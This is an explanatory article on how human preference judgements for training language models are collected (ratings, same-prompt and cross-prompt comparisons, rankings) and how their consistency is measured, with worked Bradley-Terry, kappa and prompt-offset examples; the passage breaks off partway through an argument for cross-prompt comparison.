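# Consistency of human preference judgements under joint and conditional comparison

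## Ways of asking which response is better, and how consistency is measured

Preference judgements are people's answers about which of a language model's responses is better. Developers train models on large numbers of these judgements so that the models write more of the kind of response people favour. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The judgements depend partly on how developers ask the question. They may ask the people judging, called annotators, to compare two responses to the same prompt, compare two responses to different prompts, or rank a whole set of responses. People may answer one of these questions more consistently than another, and their answers to different questions may conflict.

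To collect preference data, a developer usually samples two or more responses to a prompt from a model and shows them to an annotator, who picks the best. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Their choices stand in for a formula for what people want from a reply, which nobody has managed to write down. Each choice is only relative, so the winning response may still be wrong if the others were worse.

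The developer then uses the choices to train the model in one of two ways. The classic method starts by training a reward model, usually a converted language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The developer then trains the main model to write responses that get high numbers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the main model to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures this change against a copy of the model from before this training.

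### Four formats

Suppose a developer has the prompt "Name four fruits other than apple" and three responses to it:

- A: pear, plum, mango, grape
- B: apple, pear, plum, grape
- C: banana

The developer also has a second prompt, "How do I avoid sunburn at the beach?", with a single response, D: "Bring a towel."

| Format | What the annotator sees | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Fruit prompt with B | How good is this response, from 1 to 5? | 2 |
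| Conditional comparison | Fruit prompt with A and B | Which response is better? | A |
| Joint comparison | Fruit prompt with B, beach prompt with D | Which response serves its own prompt better? | B |
| Set ranking | Fruit prompt with A, B and C | What is the order from best to worst? | A, B, C |

Most preference data come from conditional comparisons. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding joint comparisons. The fruit prompt is adapted from an illustration in that paper. Response B loses to A but beats D, so the same response can be "rejected" in one format and "chosen" in the other.

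Ratings look like the most flexible of the four because a developer can use them to order responses afterwards, even responses to different prompts, unless the scores are tied. But people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where annotators judged aesthetic quality, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each annotator's scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

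Annotators can also grade how much better one response is than the other. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the annotator has to favour one response. Developers often discard the grades and train only on which response was chosen.

### The word "joint"

Bansal and colleagues use "joint" to refer to a prompt and its response taken together as one item, and the annotator compares two such items. Strictly, their definition includes the case where both prompts are the same, so conditional comparison is a special case of joint comparison. From here on, "joint comparison" means only the case with two different prompts, also called "cross-prompt comparison".

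In everyday English, judging responses jointly could equally mean looking at several of them at once, which is closer to set ranking. Psychologists also have an older technical use of the term. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) defines "joint evaluation" as seeing several options at the same time and comparing them, and "separate evaluation" as seeing one option at a time. By these definitions, conditional comparison, joint comparison and set ranking are all joint evaluation. Only rating is separate, and not always fully, since someone who rates responses one after another will remember the earlier ones.

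The psychological findings on joint and separate evaluation are therefore relevant to whether comparing differs from rating, but they do not directly address whether it matters that the two prompts are the same. The design in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) is more closely related to that question. In one task, people compared two captioned images and decided which caption fitted its own image better. In another, they compared captions for a single image.

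### Turning choices into scores

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden score and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The chance that an annotator picks A is the logistic function of a − b. If a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 also give 73%.

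Training fits the scores to the annotators' choices. For each comparison, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B, so a less probable choice changes the scores more. DPO uses the same formula, but a response's score is a multiple of how far training has raised its log-probability above the baseline copy's. The basic formula doesn't allow ties, though extended versions do.

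The 73% can describe two different situations. 73% of people may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B, or everyone may be unsure and pick A 73% of the time. In both cases, two randomly chosen annotators will agree about 61% of the time (0.73 squared plus 0.27 squared). But when asked again, people with firm preferences always give the same answer, while unsure people repeat theirs only 61% of the time. A researcher who measures only how often annotators agree with each other therefore cannot tell which situation holds.

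### Four kinds of consistency

**Agreement** is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. **Repeat consistency** is the share of items on which one annotator gives the same answer when asked again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistently people repeat their judgements. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 51 cases (68.0%). The figure was 34 of 46 (73.9%) where they had first called a response "much better", and 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, that gap could be due to chance. A move to "about the same" also counts as a change, so some of the 32%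 may have softened their view without reversing it. The researchers still considered the "slightly better" answers too unreliable, and kept only the "much better" ones for their reward model.

People may change their answers because they have learned from practice, so a changed answer is not always a mistake. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts and relabelled some of the texts after a long stretch of practice. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Annotators agreed with their own earlier labels at an average of 0.442, and with each other at 0.319 before the practice and 0.327 after it.

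A repeat test can also overstate consistency. An annotator who always picks the left-hand response will repeat every answer if the screen looks the same the second time, so careful researchers swap the order. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and saw some pairs again in reverse order. Depending on the kind of similarity, they gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, and the two scores never differed by more than one point. Repeating a similarity score is probably easier than repeating a preference, since two responses are equally similar whichever comes first.

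**Freedom from cycles** concerns three or more responses. An annotator who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If the annotator picks C over A, the choices form a cycle and no ranking fits them. Bradley-Terry scores can't fit them either, because each response gets a single score, and A's score can't be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models that can represent cycles by giving each response several numbers.

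Someone who flipped a coin for all three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Most published cycle rates are for models acting as judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, the rates ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, both since replaced by newer models. Definitions vary. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) counts any case where A beats B and B beats C but A fails to beat C. This includes ties between A and C, which would not complete a cycle.

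Pooled data can contain cycles even when every annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each has a coherent ordering, but the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to a single language model, whose apparent cycles can come from switching between several coherent orderings. To learn whether a person is inconsistent, a researcher has to look for cycles within that person's own answers.

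**Agreement between formats** means that two ways of putting the question lead to the same preference. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which the preference reversed. People judged two settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. One gave $600 to the participant and $800 to the neighbour, and the other gave $500 to each. When people saw both, 75% found the $600 settlement more acceptable. When people saw and rated them one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. A preference can also weaken without reversing. *Choice Bracketing revisited* replicated another classic experiment, on the pay people would offer two job candidates. The offers differed clearly when people saw one candidate, but did not differ significantly when they saw both.

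For language models, a researcher can check ratings directly against conditional comparisons, because both can cover the same two responses. Checking conditional comparisons against joint ones is harder. If A beats B under the fruit prompt, B may or may not beat D, and the two results can contradict each other only if the researcher makes an assumption that links the two prompts, such as a common scale of quality.

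### Ties and decisive answers

The tie rate is the share of judgements in which the annotator says neither option is better, and decisiveness is the share in which the annotator picks one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks were ties, so the tie rate was 18% and decisiveness was 82%.

Both figures depend on the person as well as on the material. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators, and those with higher tie rates agreed less with the group's consensus. They may have used ties to avoid difficult choices, or they may have seen less difference between the options.

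Decisiveness measures how often people choose one response over the other, but a decisive answer may not be reliable. If the form has no tie button, decisiveness is 100% whatever people think, and someone who flips a coin is as decisive as an expert. An annotator who always picks the left-hand response is also fully decisive, but picks the opposite response when the order is swapped. Language models show a similar problem. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of 20 models, notes that models that strongly favour one position are more likely to produce cycles. Checking whether people would choose the same response again requires a repeat test, ideally with the order swapped.

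### Correcting agreement for chance

Annotators who guess will still agree some of the time, and how often depends on the number of possible answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, compared with the 6.25% expected from pure guessing. The figure also depends on whether one counts agreement among all three annotators or between pairs. Two out of three agreed on another 52.54% of items, so the same data give a pairwise agreement of about 57%, against 25% for guessing.

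Uniform guessing is a crude baseline, since people rarely use all the labels equally often. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, uses the shares they actually gave. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two annotators answered independently, each with their usual mix of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

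Ties enter through pₑ. Suppose both annotators call a tie on a share t of items and split the rest evenly between the two options. By chance they both say "tie" on t² of the items. They both pick the first option on ((1 − t)/2)², and both pick the second equally often. Added up,

pₑ = t² + (1 − t)²/2

With t = 0.29, pₑ is 0.084 + 0.252, or about 0.336. If the annotators agree on 62% of items, kappa is (0.62 − 0.336)/(1 − 0.336), or 0.43. With no ties, pₑ is 0.5, and the same 62% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.24.

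| Share of ties | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 62% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 41.5% | 0.35 |
| 29% | 33.6% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.39 |
| 70% | 53.5% | 0.18 |

Chance agreement is lowest when a third of the answers are ties, because the three answers are then equally common. The 62% and the 29% both come from Bansal and colleagues' results for joint comparisons, but they describe different sets of comparisons, so the 0.43 is an illustration and not a finding of that study.

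In a forced choice, where ties are not allowed, two annotators who pick each option equally often would need a raw agreement of about 71% to reach the same kappa of 0.43. So 71% agreement in a forced choice and 62% agreement with 29% ties show almost the same consistency after correcting for chance. Comparing the raw figures alone would wrongly suggest that people were more consistent in the forced choice.

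Kappa can be very low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly all their answers fall into one category. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was 0, because two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* raises a more basic objection, that the formula unrealistically treats annotators as if they were always guessing, and so gives them no credit for agreeing because they are right. Unweighted kappa also treats "A" against "tie" and "A" against "B" as equally serious disagreements, although "A" and "tie" are closer. For comparing formats, it is safer to report raw agreement, the tie rate and kappa together than any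 one of them alone.

None of these figures is adjusted for how hard the items were. The eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* agreed 95% of the time when they compared captioned images, with a kappa of 0.85, partly because many of the pairs were far apart in quality. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, kept only the two best long research reports for each question and had experts pick the better one, so the experts faced close calls. Lower agreement on pairs like these would not mean that the annotators were less careful. Similarly, a difference in agreement between two formats may reflect the difficulty of the pairs rather than the format, unless the pairs in both are about equally far apart in quality.

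## The case for comparing two responses to the same prompt

Most developers collect conditional comparisons, partly because a fixed prompt makes the annotator's job simpler. An annotator can check two lists of fruit against the same instruction, but when comparing a list of fruit with advice about sunburn, they have to allow for one prompt being harder than the other. They may also know or care more about one of the topics.

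The advantage is easier to see if one splits an annotator's impression of a response into four parts:

impression = quality + leniency + reaction to the topic + random error

An annotator's leniency, or general generosity, is the same for every response they judge, so it cancels out in any comparison. Their reaction to the topic cancels out only if both responses answer the same prompt. A conditional comparison therefore leaves the difference in quality and the random errors, while a joint comparison also leaves the difference between the annotator's reactions to the two topics.

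If one person rates response A and another rates response B, the gap between the scores includes the difference in their leniency. A developer can avoid this by having one person rate both, but ratings on a whole-number scale are still rounded. Impressions of 3.6 and 4.3 both become a 4, so the responses tie, although someone looking at both might easily have picked the better one.

Annotators who rate also need their own sense of what each number means, while those who only pick the better of two responses don't need a scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* tried to give its annotators a shared sense of the scale by showing them reference paintings for each score level throughout the task, but they still used it very differently.

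Conditional comparisons also match the trained model's task, which is to give a good answer to the prompt the user supplies. The model never has to choose which prompt to answer. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a developer draws n responses to one prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Adding the same amount to all the scores (a prompt offset) would not change which response the developer keeps.

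### Comparison against rating

Several studies have had people both compare and rate the same kind of material. They mainly test whether people do better without a rating scale, and provide less evidence on whether the responses being compared should share a prompt.

The study closest to language-model training is *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In it, language models answered a worry about vaccination by appealing to an opinion the reader already held, such as strong support for the military. Crowdworkers judged how well each response did this, using one of two randomly assigned formats. They either scored a single response from 1 to 5, or compared two responses and picked the better one or rated them equal.

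Workers who compared responses directly agreed on 57.3% of labels, and 8.5% of the pairs were ties. When preferences were inferred from separate scores, agreement was 44.2% and ties rose to 19.5%. The difference in ties accounts for roughly half of the 13-point gap in agreement, because workers who guessed, using ties at those rates and splitting the rest evenly, would have agreed about 43% of the time in the first format and 36% in the second. Kappa is still about twice as high for direct comparison (0.26 against 0.13), though both values are low.

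The choice of annotators mattered at least as much as the format. When Stureborg and colleagues later invited back only the most accurate 8% of workers, paid them more and gave them feedback, agreement on comparisons rose to 73.2%. Some of the study's comparisons were not strictly conditional, because the two responses answered the same worry but appealed to different opinions.

Four other studies fall outside language-model training:

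- Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, showed 100 people videos of a gesturing avatar. Everyone used both formats, some starting with comparison and some with rating.
- In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 specialists rated 150 Chinese paintings and, after a two-day break, compared them in pairs.
- In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, eight people answered ten questions in each format.
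- *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed a very small group of people judging paintings.

| Study | Measure of agreement | Comparing | Rating | Time to compare | Time to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfert and colleagues | Reliability of the average answer of 12 people | 0.77 | 0.62 | 25 s per pair | 31 s per pair |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Similarity of the experts' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 | 21–28 s per pair | 12–46 s per painting |
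| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating* | Share of choices on which two people agree | 0.90 | 0.85 | 9.5 s per pair | 10.2 s per caption |
| *Modeling Art Evaluations* | Varied by condition | – | – | 10.7 s per item | 27.3 s per item |

In all three studies that measured agreement for both formats, people agreed more when comparing than when rating. But the advantage may be smaller than it looks. The painting specialists' rankings came from about 24 comparisons per painting, while their ratings used a single score per painting. When the researchers turned the ratings into choices on the same pairs, agreement was still higher for comparison, with a kappa of 0.37 versus 0.31. But the specialists always rated first, so they knew the paintings better when they compared them. In the caption study, a gap of five percentage points amounts to half a question out of ten.

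The gesture study, by Wolfert and colleagues, had the most participants and found no strong evidence for preferring either method overall. A single person's answers were unreliable in both formats, with a kappa of 0.23 for comparing and 0.14 for rating. Both formats revealed the large difference in quality between two of the systems that generated the gestures.

The evidence that comparing saves time is weaker. The caption study found no significant saving, probably because people who compare two captions have twice as much to read. The gesture study found a saving, but participants could play both videos at once only when comparing. The large saving in *Modeling Art Evaluations* comes from a task that involved no reading. Responses from language models are often long, so the caption study is probably the better guide.

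Ranking many items by comparison can also take far more judgements. The painting specialists spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating. But *Modeling Art Evaluations* estimates that for 1,000 paintings, collecting five ratings each would take 38 hours, while comparisons would take 15 hours for the smaller number it considers and 30 hours for twice as many. The extra judgements matter less for language models, because developers often need only one choice between two responses, not a full ranking.

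### Seeing both options at once

People may also prefer a different option when they see two together than when they see each alone. Hsee (1996) showed this with two second-hand music dictionaries, both published in 1993. One had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only the smaller dictionary were willing to pay $24 for it, while people who saw only the larger one were willing to pay $20. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one.

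Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so 10,000 sounds like plenty until they see a dictionary with twice as many, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Hsee (1998) calls this explanation the evaluability hypothesis, which is that people who judge something on its own often go by what is easy to evaluate rather than what is important.

In another of his experiments, people judged two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw one set at a time favoured the smaller set, but the preference reversed when people saw both. The separate judgement looks like a clear mistake here, since the owner of the larger set could throw the broken pieces away. Hsee and colleagues reviewed many studies of such reversals and explained them with the same hypothesis.

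Something similar could easily happen with language models. Suppose a user asks about the side effects of a medicine. One response gives four side effects in neat bullet points, and another gives eight in a clumsy paragraph, including a dangerous one that the first leaves out. An annotator who sees only the neat response may rate it highly without realising that anything is missing, but one who sees both has a good chance of noticing. Comparison should therefore help most with qualities such as completeness, which are hard to judge without a reference point. It won't help if both responses leave out the same side effect.

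However, most people who use a chatbot see one response at a time, so a difference that stands out only side by side may not matter to them. An annotator who sees both responses is better informed about the side effects, where there is a right answer. There may be no right answer on tone or style, and Hsee's experiments don't show that the side-by-side preference is the one to trust in those cases.

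### When ratings and comparisons disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found much more disagreement between ratings and comparisons than there would be if comparison were just a finer measure of the same preference. A finer measure would break ties between ratings but rarely contradict them. The study used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared them, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers pooled the answers of three of them.

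To compare the two formats, the researchers converted the ratings into preferences. The response with the higher rating won, and equal ratings counted as a tie. The formats counted as agreeing only if both gave the same answer out of "response 1", "response 2" and "equal". They disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5 annotated about 42,000 pairs, the formats disagreed on 58%.

| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
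|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement involved a tie in one format, and people chose opposite winners in only about one pair in seven. Ties were common in the ratings partly because the scores bunched together. About 80% of responses scored above 4, and people often gave the maximum of 7. Even on pairs where both formats produced a winner, people picked the same one only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

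Different people did the rating and the comparing, so some of this disagreement would have appeared even without a change of format. Bansal, Dang and Grover measured agreement within the comparison format by checking a fourth person's answer against the majority of the other three. They gave half a point when only one side said "equal", and the score was 62.7%. Scoring ratings against comparisons in the same way gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. So ratings matched comparisons about as well as one more person's comparisons did. However, the 63.1% uses pooled answers on both sides, and these should be steadier than one person's answers, so the format may have had some effect of its own.

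The annotators' explanations suggest that it did. In one case, those who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the denser response on its own marked it down heavily for being dense and for not following the instructions. When people rated two responses while looking at both, their ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. That fits Hsee's finding that seeing the alternative changes the judgement even when people answer on the same scale, although ordinary disagreement between people could again explain much of the difference.

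The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. People then compared these picks, and Alpaca's ordinary responses, with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The ordinary responses won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks 39.2%, and the comparison model's picks 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings model improved on ordinary Alpaca by 5.0 points and the comparison model by 4.3. A developer therefore can't show that comparisons are better training data by testing the result only with comparisons.

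### Collecting both

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings and comparisons in the same task. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs.

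The two kinds of answer matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. This suggests that ratings and comparisons need not conflict, but the design made agreement likely. Annotators saw both responses while rating, and someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 is unlikely to prefer the one they rated 3. The researchers had also removed the 10% of pairs on which annotators differed most.

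Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than a five-point scale. But some of these preferences may have come from the annotators' instructions to choose the shorter response if the two seemed otherwise tied.

The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher.

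| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

They weighted each comparison by its strength, multiplying the Bradley-Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A loss of 0.31 on a "much better" choice becomes 0.93, so training adjusts the scores more in response to clear preferences. They then exaggerated the changes that the comparisons had made to the ratings model, which raised the combined score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard at the start of October 2024.

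The combined model's lead is modest, and it was trained on more labels than either of the others. The gain also depended on the strength grades. When the researchers trained the ratings model further on comparisons without these grades, its score fell slightly, to 92.7. Developers who record only which response won may therefore be losing much of the benefit of comparisons.

These results support only part of the standard view. RewardBench tests whether a model can choose between two responses to the same prompt, which is the skill conditional comparisons are supposed to teach, and the ratings model did at least as well on it as the comparison model. But the annotators could see both responses when they gave those ratings. Showing people the two responses together may matter more than whether they answer with a choice or a score.

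## The case for comparing responses to different prompts

Joint comparisons don't require two responses to the same prompt, and developers often have only one. In a log of real conversations, for example, each prompt usually has a single response. A developer could generate a second response to every prompt, but joint comparisons can use the log as it is, because an annotator can compare any prompt and its response with any other.

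With n prompt-response pairs, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible comparisons, and this number grows quickly. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, drew 500 prompts at a time, with ten responses to each. Each prompt allows 45 conditional comparisons, which makes 22,500 in total. The 5,000 responses together allow about 12.5 million comparisons, nearly all of them joint. (Shen and colleagues give a figure of 25 million, which is what one gets by counting each comparison in both orders.)

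Joint comparison gives developers more pairs of responses to choose from. No developer would pay for millions of labels, and most of the labels would be redundant, since there are only 5,000 scores to learn. Joint comparisons also link the prompts. With conditional comparisons alone, the 500 prompts are like 500 sports leagues that never play each other. The results show which team is best in each league, but not which league is strongest.

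The Bradley-Terry model is popular for ranking chess players and sports teams, who often face many different opponents. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the model does not require two responses to share a prompt. They began by asking why developers should compare only responses to the same prompt.

### The prompt offset

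Suppose a reward model gives the two lists of fruit, A and B, scores of 0.9 and 0.7. For the beach prompt, it gives a new response E ("Wear a hat") 0.4 and response D ("Bring a towel") 0.2. Adding 0.6 to both beach scores would make them 1.0 and 0.8.

| Comparison | Original difference | Chance of first winning | New difference | Chance of first winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B (conditional) | 0.2 | 55% | 0.2 | 55% |
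| E against D (conditional) | 0.2 | 55% | 0.2 | 55% |
| B against D (joint) | 0.5 | 62% | −0.1 | 48% |

The two sets of scores make identical predictions for every conditional comparison, so no amount of conditional data can show which set is right. The joint comparison of B and D can, because B should usually win under the original scores and narrowly lose under the new ones.

The same holds for any numbers. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and add a prompt offset c(x) to every response to that prompt. For two responses to the same prompt, the new difference is

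[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

When both responses answer the same prompt, the offset cancels. When the prompts are different, c(x₁) − c(x₂) remains and changes the predicted choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the offset also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, so ranking more responses to the same prompt doesn't reveal it either.

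With 500 prompts, conditional comparisons leave 500 offsets undetermined, one for each prompt. Joint comparisons that link all the prompts leave only one, a constant added to every score, which does not affect any comparison. Ratings can also provide information about offsets, since a 4 under one prompt and a 2 under another suggest a difference in quality, but they bring back the problems of leniency and rounding.

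In practice, a reward model doesn't have a separately adjustable offset for each prompt. A single network scores all responses, and it will score responses to some prompts higher than responses to others. Conditional comparisons never correct those differences directly.

### Why the offset often makes no difference

A chatbot only chooses among responses to the prompt it receives, so it doesn't need the offset. The formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning makes this clear. Developers usually train the model to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the baseline model. (The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler, or KL, divergence, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are.) As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the best possible model under this rule gives response y the probability

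π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the baseline model's probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers call it β, but β has another meaning below.) Z(x), the sum of π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding c(x) to every score multiplies the top of the fraction and every term of Z(x) by e^(c(x)/λ), so the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the baseline model writes only E or D for the beach prompt, equally often, and λ is 0.2. If E scores 0.4 and D scores 0.2, their weights are e² (7.4) and e¹ (2.7), so E gets 73% of the probability. Adding 0.6 to both scores changes the weights to e⁵ (148.4) and e⁴ (54.6), and E still gets 73%.

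Some methods remove the offset on purpose. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each response's score with the share of the baseline model's responses to the same prompt that it beats. A response that beats 80% of them gets 0.8, and adding a constant to all the original scores for that prompt doesn't change this. With a further adjustment for how the model will be used, the method beat other training methods by 3% to 8% on win rate when models drew several responses to each prompt, so removing the offsets evidently didn't prevent good results.

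The score DPO assigns to a response differs from the reward by λ log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. DPO relies on this offset cancelling when two responses to the same prompt are compared. In a joint comparison, the two prompts have different values of Z, so the offsets don't cancel. Joint Preference Optimization, from Bansal and colleagues, is a variant of DPO that can use joint comparisons.

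### Selecting responses across prompts

The offset does matter when a developer pools the responses to many prompts and keeps the best, for example to build a training set. A developer who keeps two of the four responses above would choose A and B under the original scores, but E and A after adding 0.6 to the beach scores.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how well reward models compare responses to different prompts. Their main test used 378 prompts, with four responses each, from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one person had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six open reward models scored all 1,512 responses, and for each model the researchers kept the 454 responses with the highest scores (the top 30%).

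The average rating of the kept responses was between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection would give 2.83, and choosing by the human ratings would give 3.73.

The researchers then tried to remove each prompt's general level from the scores. They had two small language models write twelve extra responses to each prompt, and subtracted the average score of those responses from the scores of the original four. This left the order within each prompt unchanged, but replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses. The average rating fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. It also fell for two commercial models acting as judges, by 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

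So the differences between prompts in the original scores contained useful information. Three of the six reward models had trained on comparisons, and their losses were 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points. A network that learns to score accurate and complete responses highly will probably give higher scores to prompts that get many of them, even though conditional comparisons don't test this.

But the reward models were far from perfect at comparing responses across prompts. A developer could have raised the average rating by another 0.36 to 0.48 points by changing how many responses were kept from each prompt, without changing the order within any prompt. Correcting the order within prompts as well would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 points. These figures overstate the possible improvement, because only one person rated each response, and selecting by those ratings favours responses that were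 rated too high by chance.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own reward models to see whether including each prompt's average score in training helps. They used ratings from 5,239 prompts and split the training error into one part for the differences between responses to the same prompt and another for the prompt's average score. Some models learned from both parts. Others learned from the same differences, but with the averages shuffled between prompts or with no target for the average. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

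| Model size (parameters) | Gain in rating of selected responses from correct averages, against shuffled averages | The same, against no averages | Accuracy within prompts with correct averages | Accuracy within prompts with no averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.122 | 0.095 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.111 | 0.118 | 75.3% | 76.1% |

The models without averages were slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, but they selected worse responses across prompts. A benchmark such as RewardBench, which only compares responses to the same prompt, would favour the wrong models for selecting across prompts. In another experiment, using HelpSteer2 training data, the larger model with correct averages selected responses that people had rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by a Bradley-Terry model. The two models also differed in their training settings, so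 the data format may not explain the whole gap.

These experiments show that knowing each prompt's level helps with selection, but that information came from ratings, and joint comparisons might supply it better or worse. It is also unclear how much the improvement matters, because the researchers found no difference in quality between language models trained on data selected with and without the adjustment for each prompt's level.

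### Larger differences in quality

Sun and colleagues also argue that annotators will label joint comparisons correctly more often, because the two responses usually differ more in quality. This argument for joint comparisons applies even if nobody needs the offsets.

They start from the idea that a larger difference is easier to notice. If Δ is the size of the true difference in quality, then the chance that an annotator picks the better response is

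P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

The number β measures how reliably the annotator picks the better response. At β = 0, the annotator chooses at random, and as β grows, mistakes become rarer. At β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true difference in quality.

A model's two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, while its responses to different prompts can also differ in quality because it handles some prompts better than others. Sun and colleagues prove that the average share of correct labels is therefore at least as high for joint comparisons as for conditional ones, if the developer draws prompts and responses at random.

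The first of the proof's two parts covers prompts with different average quality. Moving the averages apart makes large differences more common, so accuracy rises.

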